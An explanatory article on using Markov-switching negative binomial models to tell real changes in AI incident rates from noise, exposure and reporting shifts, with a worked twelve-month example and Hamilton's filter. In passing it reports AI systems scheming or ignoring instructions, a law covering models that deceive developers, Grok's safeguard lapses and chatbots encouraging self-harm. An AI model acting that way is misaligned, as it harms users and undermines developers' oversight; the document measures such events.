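# Markov-switching negative binomial models of AI incident rates: telling a change in safety from noise

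## What incident counts measure and the question asked of them

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Several organisations keep lists of such events, and readers may naturally take the monthly totals as evidence about safety. A Markov-switching negative binomial model treats each month's count as noisy output from a process that moves between a few hidden states, each with its own incident rate. It uses the sequence of counts to estimate which state the process was in each month.

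When a developer repairs a deployed system, for example by retraining the model or adding a filter to its outputs, and reported incidents fall over the following months, someone must judge whether the system became safer. This question already matters to regulation in California, where rules in force since 28 April 2026 let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict a self-driving fleet, for instance by cutting its size or its hours. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says a manufacturer can ask for a restriction to be removed by submitting data on how it dealt with the deficiency. A drop in monthly collisions would be an obvious thing to submit, but how much it would prove depends on how the count came about.

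### What counts as an incident

AI incidents have no single agreed definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ mainly over whether to include harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to it. The European Union's AI Act also limits "serious incidents" to actual harm. California's law on frontier AI developers, SB 53, mostly does the same, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed.

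Definitions that seem clear can be hard to apply. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists Poland's purchase of military drones as a hazard, which fits the definition well enough. Its listed incidents include an experiment in which an AI agent chose a gene therapy and guided a robotic injector into a live mouse's brain, although the entry mentions no injury.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count a harm that one model spreads over many people. The archives settle this case by case. The AI Incident Database gives one incident number to a moderation system at the chat platform Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, but separate numbers to two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart. The OECD's *Record Surge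 in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor but covers more than 300 events reported in July 2026 alone. Counts are still useful, because a comparison over time depends more on keeping the unit the same than on choosing the ideal one.

### How the main records are built

The two best-known records draw on the news. Editors of the AI Incident Database number each event and attach the articles and other documents that describe it. Members of the public can also submit reports. By 19 September 2026, the numbering had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports, or between four and five reports per incident on average. The OECD monitor is eleven times as large, with about 18,712 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 31 October 2026.

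Most of that gap comes from differences in method. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated pipeline. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event and tags the groups that concern AI. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article, and the most common label decides the category. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates. The pipeline collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. One harm can therefore produce several entries if it leads to a lawsuit or a trial.

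In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning techniques with this method, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. A comparison of counts from before and after that date would mix results from two methods if it was made before the relabelling was complete.

In the hand-edited archive, the main distortion comes from what the editors pay attention to. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. They include a dense cluster from Kosovo, which Atherton found by working backwards through the local press after reports of manipulated media around an election there. He cautions that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred. Incidents can also be added years after they happen. An entry added in September 2026 concerns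 a Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of a licence-plate reader, which local television had covered in October 2022. A monthly series based on the date of entry would therefore follow the editors' workload, while one based on the date of the event would look deceptively low in its latest months because many of their incidents have not yet been added.

News editors pass over technical or minor failures, which another kind of record is meant to capture. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for screenshots and shared links of conversations in which an AI system appeared to scheme (covertly pursue a goal its user or developer did not intend) or do something related, such as ignore a direct instruction. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, kept 183,420. A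 stronger model scored those from 0 to 9 for the quality of the evidence, and 895 reached the threshold of 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Each step involves a judgement that could have been made differently, and moving the threshold would change the total a great deal, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5.

The last kind of record comes from reports required by law. Under the California rule that applied until April 2026, a company testing autonomous vehicles had to report within ten days any collision that caused damage, injury or death. The California DMV (2026) had received 915 such reports by 9 January, and Alam, Zhang and colleagues used 970, dated up to March 2026, in *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*. A legal duty makes the count depend much less on journalists and on users who happen to post, but it covers only the events the law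 names. The old rules did not require a report when a driverless car stalled in traffic without hitting anything, and the California State Assembly notes that the DMV learned of these stalls only from social media and the press. The April 2026 rules do require one, so the official series of stalls begins in 2026 regardless of any change in how the vehicles behave.

### Count, exposure, rate and reporting probability

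The *reported count*, Y, is the number of incidents recorded in one period, here a month. *Exposure*, E, is the amount of use in that period that could produce incidents, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *incident rate*, λ, is the number of true incidents per unit of exposure, which a safety change is meant to lower. The *reporting probability*, q, is the chance that a true incident is recorded.

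A month with exposure E produces Eλ true incidents on average. A fraction q of them reach the record. The *expected count*, μ, which is the mean of the reported count, is therefore

μ = q × E × λ.

An analyst sees Y, which scatters around μ, and sometimes has a measurement of E, but never observes q or λ directly. The counts can only be used to estimate the product μ = qEλ. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a month (E = 1, in millions), with 40 true incidents per million (λ = 40), and each incident has an even chance of coming to light (q = 0.5). The expected count is 0.5 × 1 × 40 = 20. It would fall to 10 if the number of conversations, the true incident rate or the chance of detection halved.

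| What happened | q | E (million conversations) | λ (per million) | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| The system became safer | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| People used it less | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| People reported less | 0.25 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

The developer achieved something only in the first of these events. Small changes in all three factors can affect the expected count as much as one large change. If each factor falls by a fifth, the expected count drops from 20 to 10.24.

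Exposure does change this much in practice. Autonomous vehicles on California testing permits covered 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024, less than half the previous year's figure, according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025). The California DMV (2026) announced that they covered more than 9 million miles the following year. With q and λ fixed, collisions in testing would have halved and then doubled, and a software update at the start of the low-mileage year could have appeared to improve safety even if it had no effect.

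Dividing incidents by miles corrects for exposure only if both cover the same driving. In California they did not quite match, because companies also sent the DMV crash reports for vehicles in commercial service, which run on a separate permit and whose miles are not in the testing totals. Waymo, the largest operator, drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, far more than all the testing combined. Dividing all the collision reports by the test miles would therefore greatly overstate the rate. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) now covers both collisions and miles under every type of permit, which makes this one of the few AI records with a matching measure of exposure.

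For chatbots no such measure is public, so analysts have to construct one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. In its worked example, the exposure is conversations in which users in the United States seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. Using figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, extended to its competitors by assumption, the paper estimates 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with about 2.4 million and 4 million bad outcomes. The number of bad outcomes rose by a factor of about 1.7, while the rate fell from roughly 60 per cent of these conversations to 33 per cent.

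For the same question, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries in the news-based OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Estimated harm per conversation nearly halved over the same period, but a reader of the raw entries would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimate is uncertain, however. With rough allowances for error in each input, the same calculation gives a probability of 58.6 per cent that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and 9.8 per cent that both grew. In the remaining cases, at least one trend was too flat to count as a rise or a fall.

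One property of the formula helps. A comparison of two periods depends only on ratios:

μ₂/μ₁ = (q₂/q₁) × (E₂/E₁) × (λ₂/λ₁).

An unknown reporting probability cancels out of comparisons over time if it stays constant. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more reliable than absolute figures. But the condition is hard to meet, because a safety change often comes with an announcement, a new reporting button or a burst of press interest, and any of these can change q in the same month that the developer hopes to see λ change.

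### The running example

The following invented series gives the reported incidents of one AI system over twelve months, with a safety change between the sixth and seventh months.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported count | 17 | 31 | 12 | 22 | 9 | 29 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 8 |

The first six months had 120 incidents, a mean of 20 per month, and the last six had 60, a mean of 10. We assume for now that exposure and reporting probability are constant, so any lasting change in μ must be a change in λ. Even then, the answer is not obvious, because the two halves overlap. Months 3 and 5, before the change, had fewer incidents than month 8, after it.

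The simplest account of such scatter is the Poisson model. It describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady rate, and it gives the probability of a count y as

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) μ^y / y!

where y! is the product of the whole numbers up to y. If true incidents follow this distribution, and each enters the record independently with probability q, the reported count follows it too, with mean qEλ. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so with μ = 20 the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5.

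An analyst who trusted this model would conclude that the incident rate had changed. If the rate had stayed the same, each of the 180 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either half of the year. The expected split would then be 90 and 90, with a standard deviation of √180/2, or about 6.7. The actual split of 120 and 60 is 4.5 standard deviations away, which is far too large a difference to attribute to chance under this model.

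But the same model fits the individual months badly. With a mean of 20, about 97 per cent of months should have between 11 and 29 incidents. Two of the first six months, with 31 and 9 incidents, fall outside that range, and the developer had not yet changed anything. Whatever caused this extra variation could also have caused the difference between the two halves of the year, and the calculation above leaves it out. The negative binomial distribution includes a separate parameter for it.

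Extra scatter comes in two forms that call for different treatment. It may be independent from month to month, as when one month happens to contain a cluster of related failures that doesn't affect the next month's count. It may also persist for several months. For example, a method for tricking a chatbot into harmful answers may circulate until the developer blocks it, or readers may send in more cases while a newspaper runs a series on AI failures. The method raises λ and the newspaper series raises q, but both appear in the counts as several high months in a row followed by a return to the earlier level.

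A *regime* is a hidden state of the system with its own incident rate. In the running example, it is natural to assume two regimes, a high-rate one with about 20 reported incidents a month and a low-rate one with about 10. "Hidden" means that the analyst must infer the regime from the counts alone. "Markov-switching" means that the chance of moving to the other regime next month depends only on the present regime. This definition doesn't tie regimes to the safety change, so the system could have switched to the low-rate regime for unrelated reasons, and it could switch back.

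So the fall from 20 to 10 has three possible explanations: the safety change lowered the rate permanently, independent noise happened to make counts lower in the second half of the year, or a temporary spell of high counts ended at about the time of the change. The timing in the third explanation is plausible because developers tend to act when incidents are frequent, and month 6, just before the change, had 29. If bad spells prompt repairs, many repairs will come shortly before an improvement that would have happened anyway.

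The explanations predict different future counts. If independent noise produced the fall, the underlying mean was 15 all along, and month 13 should bring about 15 incidents regardless of how low month 12 was. If the change is lasting, every month from month 13 onwards should bring about 10. If the system has entered a quiet spell, the next month or two should also bring about 10, but the counts should later climb back towards 20. Six low months fit a quiet spell almost as well as they fit a permanent improvement.

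## Why incident counts scatter more than a Poisson model allows

The usual remedy for the Poisson model's poor fit to the individual months is to let the mean itself vary from month to month.

### A Poisson count with a varying mean

Suppose that chance multiplies each month's expected count by a factor v. In an ordinary month v is close to 1, while v = 1.5 means that conditions that month produced half as many incidents again as usual. Given v, the count is still Poisson, with mean μv:

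P(Y = y | v) = e^(−μv) (μv)^y / y!

The factor needs a distribution of its own. The standard choice is the gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has a longer tail on the high side. With mean 1 and variance α, its density is

f(v) = v^(1/α − 1) e^(−v/α) / (Γ(1/α) α^(1/α))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole (Γ(n) = (n − 1)! when n is whole). An analyst sees the count but not v, so the probability of a count y has to average over every value v could have taken. In the product of the two expressions above, the terms containing v combine to v^(y + 1/α − 1) e^(−v(μ + 1/α)). This has the same shape as a gamma density, so its integral is known: Γ(y + 1/α) / (μ + 1/α)^(y + 1/α). Tidying up gives the negative binomial distribution:

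P(Y = y) = [Γ(y + 1/α) / (y! Γ(1/α))] × [αμ / (1 + αμ)]^y × [1 / (1 + αμ)]^(1/α)

The count has mean μ because v averages 1. Its variance is μ + αμ², where the *dispersion parameter* α is the variance of v. The first term is the average Poisson variance around a given mean μv, and the second is the variance of that mean. As α shrinks to zero, v approaches 1 and the model becomes Poisson.

Statisticians choose the gamma distribution mainly because the integral then has a closed form. Lawless (1987), in *Negative binomial and mixed Poisson regression*, examined cases where the true factor follows a distribution with a longer tail. In large samples with no explanatory variables, the negative binomial model understated the variance of the estimated mean by at most about 10 per cent in the cases he tried, so including the factor matters much more than getting its exact distribution right.

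For the first half of the running example, with its mean of 20, take α = 0.2. The factor then has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, and in nine months out of ten the underlying mean lies somewhere between 8 and 37. The variance of the count is 20 + 0.2 × 400 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10, against 4.5 under the Poisson model. Since 1/α is a whole number here, the formula can be worked by hand:

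P(Y = y) = [(y + 4)! / (y! 4!)] × 0.2^5 × 0.8^y

Adding this up from 0 to 9 gives a probability of about 13 per cent for a month with 9 or fewer incidents, compared with about 0.5 per cent under the Poisson model. The probability of a month with 31 or more is about 14 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent. The two months that had seemed incompatible with a steady rate are therefore consistent with one.

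### What makes the mean vary

A single flaw can harm many users at once. In January 2026 people found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would produce sexualised images of real people, including minors, after what the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) describes as lapses in its safeguards. The OECD's later *Grok AI Deepfake Scandal Prompts International Investigations and Regulatory Action* (2026) puts the number of images in the millions, but these were not independent accidents. The same pattern occurs on a smaller scale in what the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls "variants", which are distinct incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. Each variant adds to the count, even though one defect may have caused them all.

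Copycat misuse has a similar effect, even without a new flaw. When a method works, other people copy it, so one incident makes the next more likely. Atherton (2026) reviewed the 108 incident IDs added between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that the most repetitive group was impersonation scams, many of which used a public figure's likeness to promote a fake investment. He calls them "repeated variations on the same playbook".

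A single event can also enter the record more than once. The Grok entries quoted above are dated 2 January and 1 April, and the monitor has another from 3 January, the OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026). If events are Poisson with mean M and each one enters the record m times, the count is m times a Poisson number. Its mean is mM and its variance is m²M, or m times the mean. To avoid this, the AI Incident Database's rules put a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's response under the existing incident number. However, Atherton and McGregor let editors give a campaign its own number in addition to the numbers of its component events. Counting the database's reports instead of its incidents would count each event once for every report filed under it.

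Finally, if monthly use varies by about 20 per cent around its usual level and nobody measures it, this variation adds 0.2² = 0.04 to α. It would have to be about 45 per cent to produce α = 0.2 on its own.

### Scatter that lasts and scatter that does not

The derivation assumed an independent v each month, but many of the causes just described last longer than a month. For example, press interest in Grok was still producing new entries three months after the first.

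An average over several months is much less precise if the months share one value of v than if each has its own independent value. With independent values, α = 0.2 and a monthly mean of 20, the average of six months has a standard deviation of 10/√6, or about 4.1. If all six months shared one value of v, each month's count would still have a standard deviation of 10, but the average would have one of about 9.1, making it only slightly more precise than a single month's count. This is because a high v would raise all six counts together.

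The sample variance can't distinguish the two cases because it ignores the order of the counts. Shuffling the first six counts, for example, leaves it at 80. Distinguishing the cases therefore requires looking at the order. In the running example, high and low months alternate before the safety change (17, 31, 12, 22, 9, 29). This is hard to reconcile with a cause that lasted several months, though six counts are few to judge by.

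Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *A novel correction method for modelling parameter-driven autocorrelated time series*, note that counts such as daily deaths are generally correlated over time, but commonly used regression models treat them as independent. This can make standard errors too small and cause too many false alarms. A Markov-switching negative binomial model uses the dispersion parameter α to capture independent scatter and the regimes to capture lasting scatter. Switching between regimes also widens the spread of counts over a long series.

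### How the scatter grows with use

A common alternative to the variance μ + αμ² is the quasi-Poisson form, which makes the variance a constant multiple of the mean, θμ. At a mean of 20, θ = 5 and α = 0.2 both give a variance of 100. The two forms give different variances when the expected count changes, so distinguishing them requires data from more than one level of use.

| Expected count | Standard deviation, μ + 0.2μ² | As share of mean | Standard deviation, 5μ | As share of mean |
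|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 55% | 7.1 | 71% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 200 | 91 | 45% | 32 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 896 | 45% | 100 | 5% |

If the variance is a constant multiple of the mean, a system with a hundred times as much use has counts that vary far less relative to their mean, and a modest change in the incident rate becomes easy to see. With a quadratic variance, which adds α times the square of the mean, the standard deviation never drops below √α times the mean, however many people use the system.

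The right form for the variance depends on what causes the scatter. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) that works on every copy of a model adds incidents in proportion to the number of users, so the quadratic form fits. If the scatter comes from duplicate records, and each event yields about five entries however many users the system has, the variance stays at five times the mean. Growth can also come from adding separate deployments, each with its own flaws and trends in use. If L such deployments have the same mean and the same α, their total has a dispersion parameter of α/L, so the variance is again a constant multiple of the mean. Most AI products probably lie between these cases, but a single model serving all its users through one interface is much closer to the jailbreak case.

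The choice between a quasi-Poisson and a negative binomial model can change an estimate as well as its margin of error. In *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007) fitted both to aerial counts of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska, adjusting for date, time of day and tide. The two estimates of the number of seals were 38,884 and 80,609. They differed because each model weights observations according to their assumed variance. The quasi-Poisson weight rises in proportion to the mean, while the negative binomial weight levels off at 1/α, so a site with 20 seals counted nearly as much as one with 100. The small sites happened to show a steep decline over the survey dates, and the negative binomial model applied that decline to the large sites too. Ver Hoef and Boveng preferred the quasi-Poisson estimate here. To choose between the models, they recommend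 grouping observations by fitted mean, averaging the squared errors in each group and plotting those averages against the mean to see whether they rise in a straight line or a curve.

The running example allows a crude version of this check. The sample variance is 80 in the first half of the year and 13.6 in the second, nearly a sixfold drop, while the mean halved. The constant multiple predicts a twofold drop and the quadratic form at most a fourfold one, so the quadratic form comes closer, but variances from six counts are too erratic to decide between them. A more practical reason to use the negative binomial here is that inferring a hidden regime requires the probability of each particular count, and the quasi-Poisson model specifies only a mean and a variance.

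### Estimating α from a dozen counts

The simplest estimate sets the sample variance equal to μ + αμ² and solves for α. This gives (80 − 20)/20² = 0.15 for the first six months and (13.6 − 10)/10² = 0.036 for the last six. To get one value for the whole year, an analyst can give each half its own mean and divide each squared error by its predicted variance. The analyst then chooses the α that makes these ratios add up to the number of counts minus the number of means, here 12 − 2 = 10, which gives 0.10. Maximum likelihood, which picks the α under which the observed counts are most probable, gives 0.09.

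Both figures assume that the mean changed in the middle of the year. An analyst who assumes a single mean of 15 must treat the drop as scatter and gets an estimate of 0.24. The estimate of the noise therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes that the mean changed, which is what the estimate is supposed to help determine.

None of these values is precise. In large samples, the simple estimate from n counts with a common mean has a variance, as Lawless reports, of

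2(1 + α)(1 + αμ)² / (nμ²).

With α = 0.2 and μ = 20, this variance equals 0.15/n, where n is the number of monthly counts. A year of counts gives a standard error of 0.11, more than half of α itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 60 months, and no deployed AI model stays the same for five years. On this evidence, 0.2 is as defensible as 0.1 for the running example.

Maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate scatter. Robinson and Smyth (2007), in *Small Sample Estimation of Negative Binomial Dispersion, with applications to SAGE data*, attribute this to estimating the mean from the same data. The fitted mean is closer to the counts than the true mean is, so the errors around it look smaller. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, adds that a small sample often contains none of the rare, very high counts that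 would reveal a long tail. He simulated 10,000 data sets for each of many combinations of mean, dispersion and sample size. Samples of ten gave unreliable estimates, usually with too little scatter, and the nominal 90 per cent intervals generally contained the true value less than 90 per cent of the time. His means ranged only from 0.5 to 3, and the bias shrank as the mean rose, so estimates for a series averaging 15 should be somewhat less biased.

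In extreme cases, the estimate of α falls to zero. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020), in *Accurate inference in negative binomial regression*, drew 10,000 samples of 20 counts from a distribution with a mean of 2 and an α of 0.5. In 535 of them the sample variance was below the mean, so the data looked less variable than a Poisson model predicts, even though the true distribution was heavily overdispersed. They also derived corrections for the bias, which raised the estimate of α from 0.049 to between 0.065 and 0.069 for 18 counts of bacterial colonies from a laboratory test for mutagens.

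### What a wrong α does to a before-and-after comparison

Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two halves' means, which for a halving is ln 2, or 0.69. By the formula in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, each half contributes (1/μ + α)/n to its variance, where n is the number of months. For the running example the standard error is therefore

√[(1/20 + α)/6 + (1/10 + α)/6].

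| α used | Standard error | Drop in standard errors | 95% interval for the new mean as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Poisson) | 0.16 | 4.4 | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.28 to 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.23 to 1.09 |

Depending on α, the same twelve counts make the evidence for a drop look overwhelming, fairly convincing or inconclusive, and every value of α from 0.1 to 0.4 is within two standard errors of 0.2. Even the last column is calculated as if the scatter were independent from month to month.

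Suppose the true α is 0.2 and the mean stayed at 15 all year. A test meant to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would raise one about 33 per cent of the time if the analyst used the Poisson model, about 12 per cent with α = 0.1, and about 1 per cent with α = 0.4. But setting α too high also makes the test miss more real changes. If the mean fell from 20 to 10, the test would detect it about 63 per cent of the time with the correct α and only 39 per cent with α = 0.4. Robinson and Smyth found the same pattern in simulated gene data, where underestimating α produced too many false discoveries and overestimating it made the test conservative. Since maximum likelihood tends to underestimate α, a developer who relies on it will too often announce an improvement that didn't happen.

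Lawless analyses counts of damage incidents to cargo ships, a real case that closely resembles the AI problem. Months in service are the exposure, and one question is whether the incident rate differed between ships' operation in 1960–74 and in 1975–79. The maximum likelihood estimate of α was exactly zero, and the rate was then about 46 per cent higher in the later period, a difference of more than three standard errors. The estimate of α based on squared errors was 0.149, with a standard error of 0.113. With this estimate, the rate was still about 40 per cent higher in the later period, but the difference was only 1.4 standard errors. There were 35 observations, nearly three times as many as in a year of monthly counts, though the model also had nine coefficients to fit.

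Collecting more months of data takes time, but α can also be estimated from several similar series together. Robinson and Smyth had as few as three counts per gene and estimated one α shared by all the genes. By the large-sample formula above, ten AI systems with a year of counts each, all averaging 20 incidents a month, would reduce the standard error from 0.11 to about 0.035, if they share the same α. Each system still needs its own mean, because combining the counts would make differences between systems look like scatter. But estimating many separate means preserves the bias. With 100 genes and three counts for each, maximum likelihood still grossly underestimated α. Robinson and Smyth largely removed the bias by using the probability of each gene's counts given their total, which does not depend on the unknown mean.

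## The hidden regime and the filter that estimates it

The usual method of inferring hidden regimes from a series comes from the study of recessions. In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, Hamilton (1989) treated US output growth after the Second World War as a series whose average occasionally jumps between two values. Economists see the growth figures but not the jumps, so they have to infer from the figures whether and when a jump happened.

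### Hamilton's recessions

In Hamilton's model, the economy is in one of two regimes each quarter. Growth equals the regime's mean plus a normally distributed error, which has the same variance in both regimes and may depend on the errors of the previous four quarters. Hamilton gave the model no recession dates. He estimated that output fell by an average of 0.36 per cent a quarter in one regime and rose by an average of 1.16 per cent a quarter in the other (reprinted in Boldin (1996), *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*). The first regime had a 0.755 chance of continuing into the next quarter and the second a 0.905 chance, so they lasted about 4 and 10.5 quarters on average. The two regimes look very much like recessions and expansions, and Hamilton proposed the method as an objective way to date recessions.

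In *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, Hamilton (2014) later checked a simpler version, in which growth depends only on the current regime, against the official recession dates. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research sets these dates after weighing many indicators, which may take years. In the quarters the committee classed as expansions, output grew at an average of 4.5 per cent a year, and the next quarter was also an expansion 95 per cent of the time. Maximum likelihood estimates from the output data alone were very similar.

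Boldin re-estimated the 1989 specification on revised data for the same years and could recover Hamilton's estimates only by starting the search for the best fit from particular values. Two other solutions fitted better. In both, the bad regime was a slump of about 1.6 or 2.1 per cent that seldom or never lasted more than one quarter, which is too short to be a recession in the usual sense. When he extended the data by two years, to 1986, Hamilton's solution disappeared. Hamilton had 131 quarters of data, whereas a year of monthly incident counts has only twelve values, so an analyst who finds two plausible regimes in such a series should check whether other solutions fit just as well.

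The simpler version has the better record. Hamilton has used it since 2005 to publish a quarterly probability that the United States was in recession, and he never revises a figure after publishing it. As of July 2026, the latest value in his *GDP-Based Recession Indicator Index* was 7 per cent, for the first quarter of 2026.

The mathematics is older than its use in economics. Baum and Petrie (1966), in *Statistical Inference for Probabilistic Functions of Finite State Markov Chains*, studied series that depend on an unobserved chain of states, and they and two colleagues followed it with *A Maximization Technique Occurring in the Statistical Analysis of Probabilistic Functions* (1970). Speech recognition engineers, who called such models hidden Markov models, then used the theory to track how the spectrum of a voice changes over time, as *An Introduction to the Application of the Theory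 of Probabilistic Functions* (1983) describes. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, credits the version without dependence on earlier observations to this older work. He contributed an algorithm that computes everything of interest in one pass through the data. The count model below also has no dependence on earlier observations, and his algorithm runs on it unchanged.

### Counts in place of growth rates

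At each step, the algorithm needs only the probability of the new observation under each regime. Hamilton points out that this probability need not come from a normal distribution, so an analyst can use the negative binomial instead without changing the rest of the algorithm.

Replacing the normal distribution with the negative binomial changes how much each observation counts as evidence. For regimes averaging 10 and 20 incidents, two normal distributions with equal variance put the neutral observation, the one that favors neither regime, halfway between the means at 15. The variance of a negative binomial count rises with its mean. With α = 0.2, it is 30 in the low-rate regime and 100 in the high-rate one, which moves the neutral point down to 14.

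Road safety offers the closest precedent. *Markov switching negative binomial models* (Malyshkina, Mannering and Tarko, 2008) analyses 5,769 accidents on 335 stretches of interstate highway in Indiana over 260 weeks. In its model, all the stretches share one hidden state, which can change from week to week, and each state has its own negative binomial distribution. The state with fewer accidents was more common and was associated with better weather. The model contained no weather data, so the hidden state reflected a real cause that it had left out.

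One incident can also cause another, as in copycat misuse. *Modelling corporate defaults* (2018) addresses the equivalent problem in finance, where one company's failure can cause others to fail. Its model of US default counts has two regimes, and in one of them past defaults affect the chance of further defaults. This makes the calculation harder, because the expected count then depends on the whole history of regimes, not only the current one. The simpler model used here assumes that, given the current regime, this month's count doesn't depend on last month's.

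### The two-regime model

Call the high-rate regime H and the low-rate regime L. The *transition probabilities* form a matrix whose rows each add up to one:

| | To H | To L |
|---|---|---|
| From H | p_HH | 1 − p_HH |
| From L | 1 − p_LL | p_LL |

If a regime continues from one month to the next with probability p, it lasts exactly k months with probability p^(k−1)(1 − p), and 1/(1 − p) months on average. With p = 0.95, the average is 20 months and the chance of leaving is 5 per cent every month, however long the regime has already lasted. This assumption is doubtful for AI incidents, because a developer becomes more likely to act the longer a bad spell continues, but letting the chance vary would add parameters that can't be estimated reliably from a short series.

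Over a long period, the system spends a share (1 − p_HH)/(2 − p_HH − p_LL) of its time in the low-rate regime, which is one half when both chances of staying are 0.95. The running example then has a long-run mean of 15. Malyshkina (2008), in *Markov Switching Models*, gives the variance as the average of the two regimes' variances plus a term for the gap between their means. Here that is

½ × 30 + ½ × 100 + ¼ × (20 − 10)² = 90.

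A single negative binomial distribution with the same mean would need α = 1/3 to reach a variance of 90, even though α is 0.2 within each regime.

In regime j, the count for month t follows the negative binomial distribution with mean

μ = q × E_t × λ_j,

where E_t is that month's exposure and λ_j is the regime's incident rate. Taking logarithms gives

ln μ = ln E_t + ln(qλ_j).

The term ln E_t is the *offset*. Its coefficient is fixed at one, so doubling use doubles the expected count, and the regimes describe a rate. Offsets are standard in models of counts. *dsp* (2026), a software package, uses one in a negative binomial model whose rate can drift or break. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for repeated count outcomes using negative binomial margins* (2026) uses one for patients with different follow-up times.

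Leaving out the offset can change which regime the evidence favours. Suppose that use of the system doubles and 16 incidents occur in a month. With the offset, the expected counts are 40 in the high-rate regime and 20 in the low-rate regime, and 16 incidents favour the low-rate regime by 3.5 to 1. Without it, the expected counts stay at 20 and 10, and the same 16 incidents favour the high-rate regime by 1.4 to 1.

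Malyshkina and colleagues also let α differ between regimes. In the running example, α is 0.2 in both regimes. Exposure and reporting probability stay constant, as before, and the regime means are 20 and 10.

### Predict, weigh, normalise

The *filtered probability* is the probability of a regime in a given month, based on the counts up to and including that month. We write f_t for the filtered probability of the low-rate regime in month t. The filter computes it from the previous month's value in three steps.

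**Predict.** Before the new count arrives, the system may have switched. The predicted probability of the low-rate regime adds the chance that it was there and stayed to the chance that it was in the high-rate regime and moved:

π_t = p_LL × f_(t−1) + (1 − p_HH) × (1 − f_(t−1)).

With a 0.95 chance of staying in either regime, this becomes π_t = 0.05 + 0.9 × f_(t−1). The prediction therefore always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, even if the previous month's regime is known with certainty.

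The filter weighs the two regimes by multiplying each one's predicted probability by the probability of the new count under that regime. The products are π_t × g_L(Y_t) and (1 − π_t) × g_H(Y_t), where g_L and g_H are the two negative binomial probabilities.

**Normalise.** Divide the first product by the sum of the two, so that the probabilities of the two regimes add up to one:

f_t = π_t g_L(Y_t) / [π_t g_L(Y_t) + (1 − π_t) g_H(Y_t)].

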